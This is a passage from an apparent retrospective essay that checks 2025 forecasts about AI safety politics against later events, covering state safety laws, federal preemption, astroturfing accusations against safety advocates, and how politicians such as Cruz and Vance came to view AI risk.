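| September 2025, Leicht: extremists will discredit the experts | Little sign of it |

State safety laws drew the opposition Leicht predicted, including a super PAC network and a presidential order. But he looks wrong that the rewards would be too small to justify the trouble. California, New York and Illinois now have safety laws, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed a stricter federal one. That would change if the federal bill fails and Congress overrides the state laws anyway.

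Leicht's forecast of astroturfing accusations came true in November 2025, when David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The later suspicion that effective altruists were secretly behind Humans First is almost exactly what Leicht had imagined. Advocates did give their critics something to point to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups coaching online video makers in Berkeley. But the accusation hasn't obviously hurt the advocates. A year after Sacks made it, Congress still hadn't passed preemption.

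The Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was the kind of event Leicht feared most. Illinois's governor signed the strictest state AI safety law less than three months later. In September, METR's opponents objected more to its ties and politics than to anything protesters had done.

Soares had also made two smaller bets. In January 2025 Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, about killer robots annihilating humanity. Later Vance said he didn't know whether America could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause. Friends of Soares saw both remarks as bad signs, but he thought both men were starting to engage with the danger. By September 2026 Cruz was openly frightened, though it took Coxon's resignation to frighten him. Vance still preferred voluntary agreements to regulation.
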